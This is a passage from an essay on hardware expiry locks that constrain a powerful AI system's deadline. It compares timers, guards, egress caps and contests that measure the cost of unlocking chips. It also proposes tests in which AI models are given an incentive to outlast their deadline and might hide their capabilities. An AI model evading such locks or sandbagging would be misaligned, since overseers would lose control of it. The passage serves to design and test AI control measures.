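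Independence is hard to arrange. Petrie suggests producing several physical layouts from one description of the lock's logic. This helps if someone tampers with a layout, but any mistake in the logic will appear in all of them. Two teams that write separate logic may still use the same chip design software, because three companies dominate that market, according to Tom's Hardware. They may also use AI assistants with similar blind spots, or misread the same specification.

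A different kind of lock would share fewer of these causes of failure. The makers could add a simple timer to the site's power supply. The timer would be built by another company from older parts and sealed in a room that the operator's staff can't enter, so a flaw in the chips wouldn't affect it. Someone who persuaded the guards could still defeat it, so the timer's guards and the chips' guards should work for different organisations.

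### What would change each side's mind

For a mandate that requires acting in the world, the strongest design from these parts combines embedded blocks that accept a fixed number of licences, a separate power timer, a guarded site and a tight egress cap. People would judge this design differently depending on which of the three views of deadlines they hold.

Tegmark and Omohundro would probably welcome the blocks, because fixed circuits with a short specification are well suited to proof. They would have less confidence in the guards and the cap, and would want locks on all other capable hardware too. A fair test of their view would be to publish a verified lock and invite people to break samples of it. One break might only show that the model of the hardware was incomplete. If attackers kept finding new effects that the model missed after each correction to it, that would be strong evidence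 that proofs about chips can't secure them against a more capable adversary.

By Petrie's standard, the design fails if anyone can repeatedly unlock chips for less than $100,000 each, the most that the assumed attacker can afford. A contest could measure that cost. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a possible model, in which four teams of 23 chip designers in total defended their layouts against three expert attackers. A contest for an expiry lock should also include attackers who are only allowed to run software on the chip, since the system would start with only that access. A result just above $100,000 would not be very reassuring, because the estimate for secure processors was 170 times too high.

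Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that the failure tree contains only the routes its designers thought of. The makers could test this objection by giving successive generations of AI models a replica of the site, the full design and a strong incentive to outlast the deadline, then recording whether each successful attempt used a listed route. If unlisted routes stopped appearing while the models became much more capable, the objection would be weaker, provided that the models weren't hiding what they could do. But no test before the mandate could persuade someone who believes that results from weaker systems are no evidence about a stronger one.
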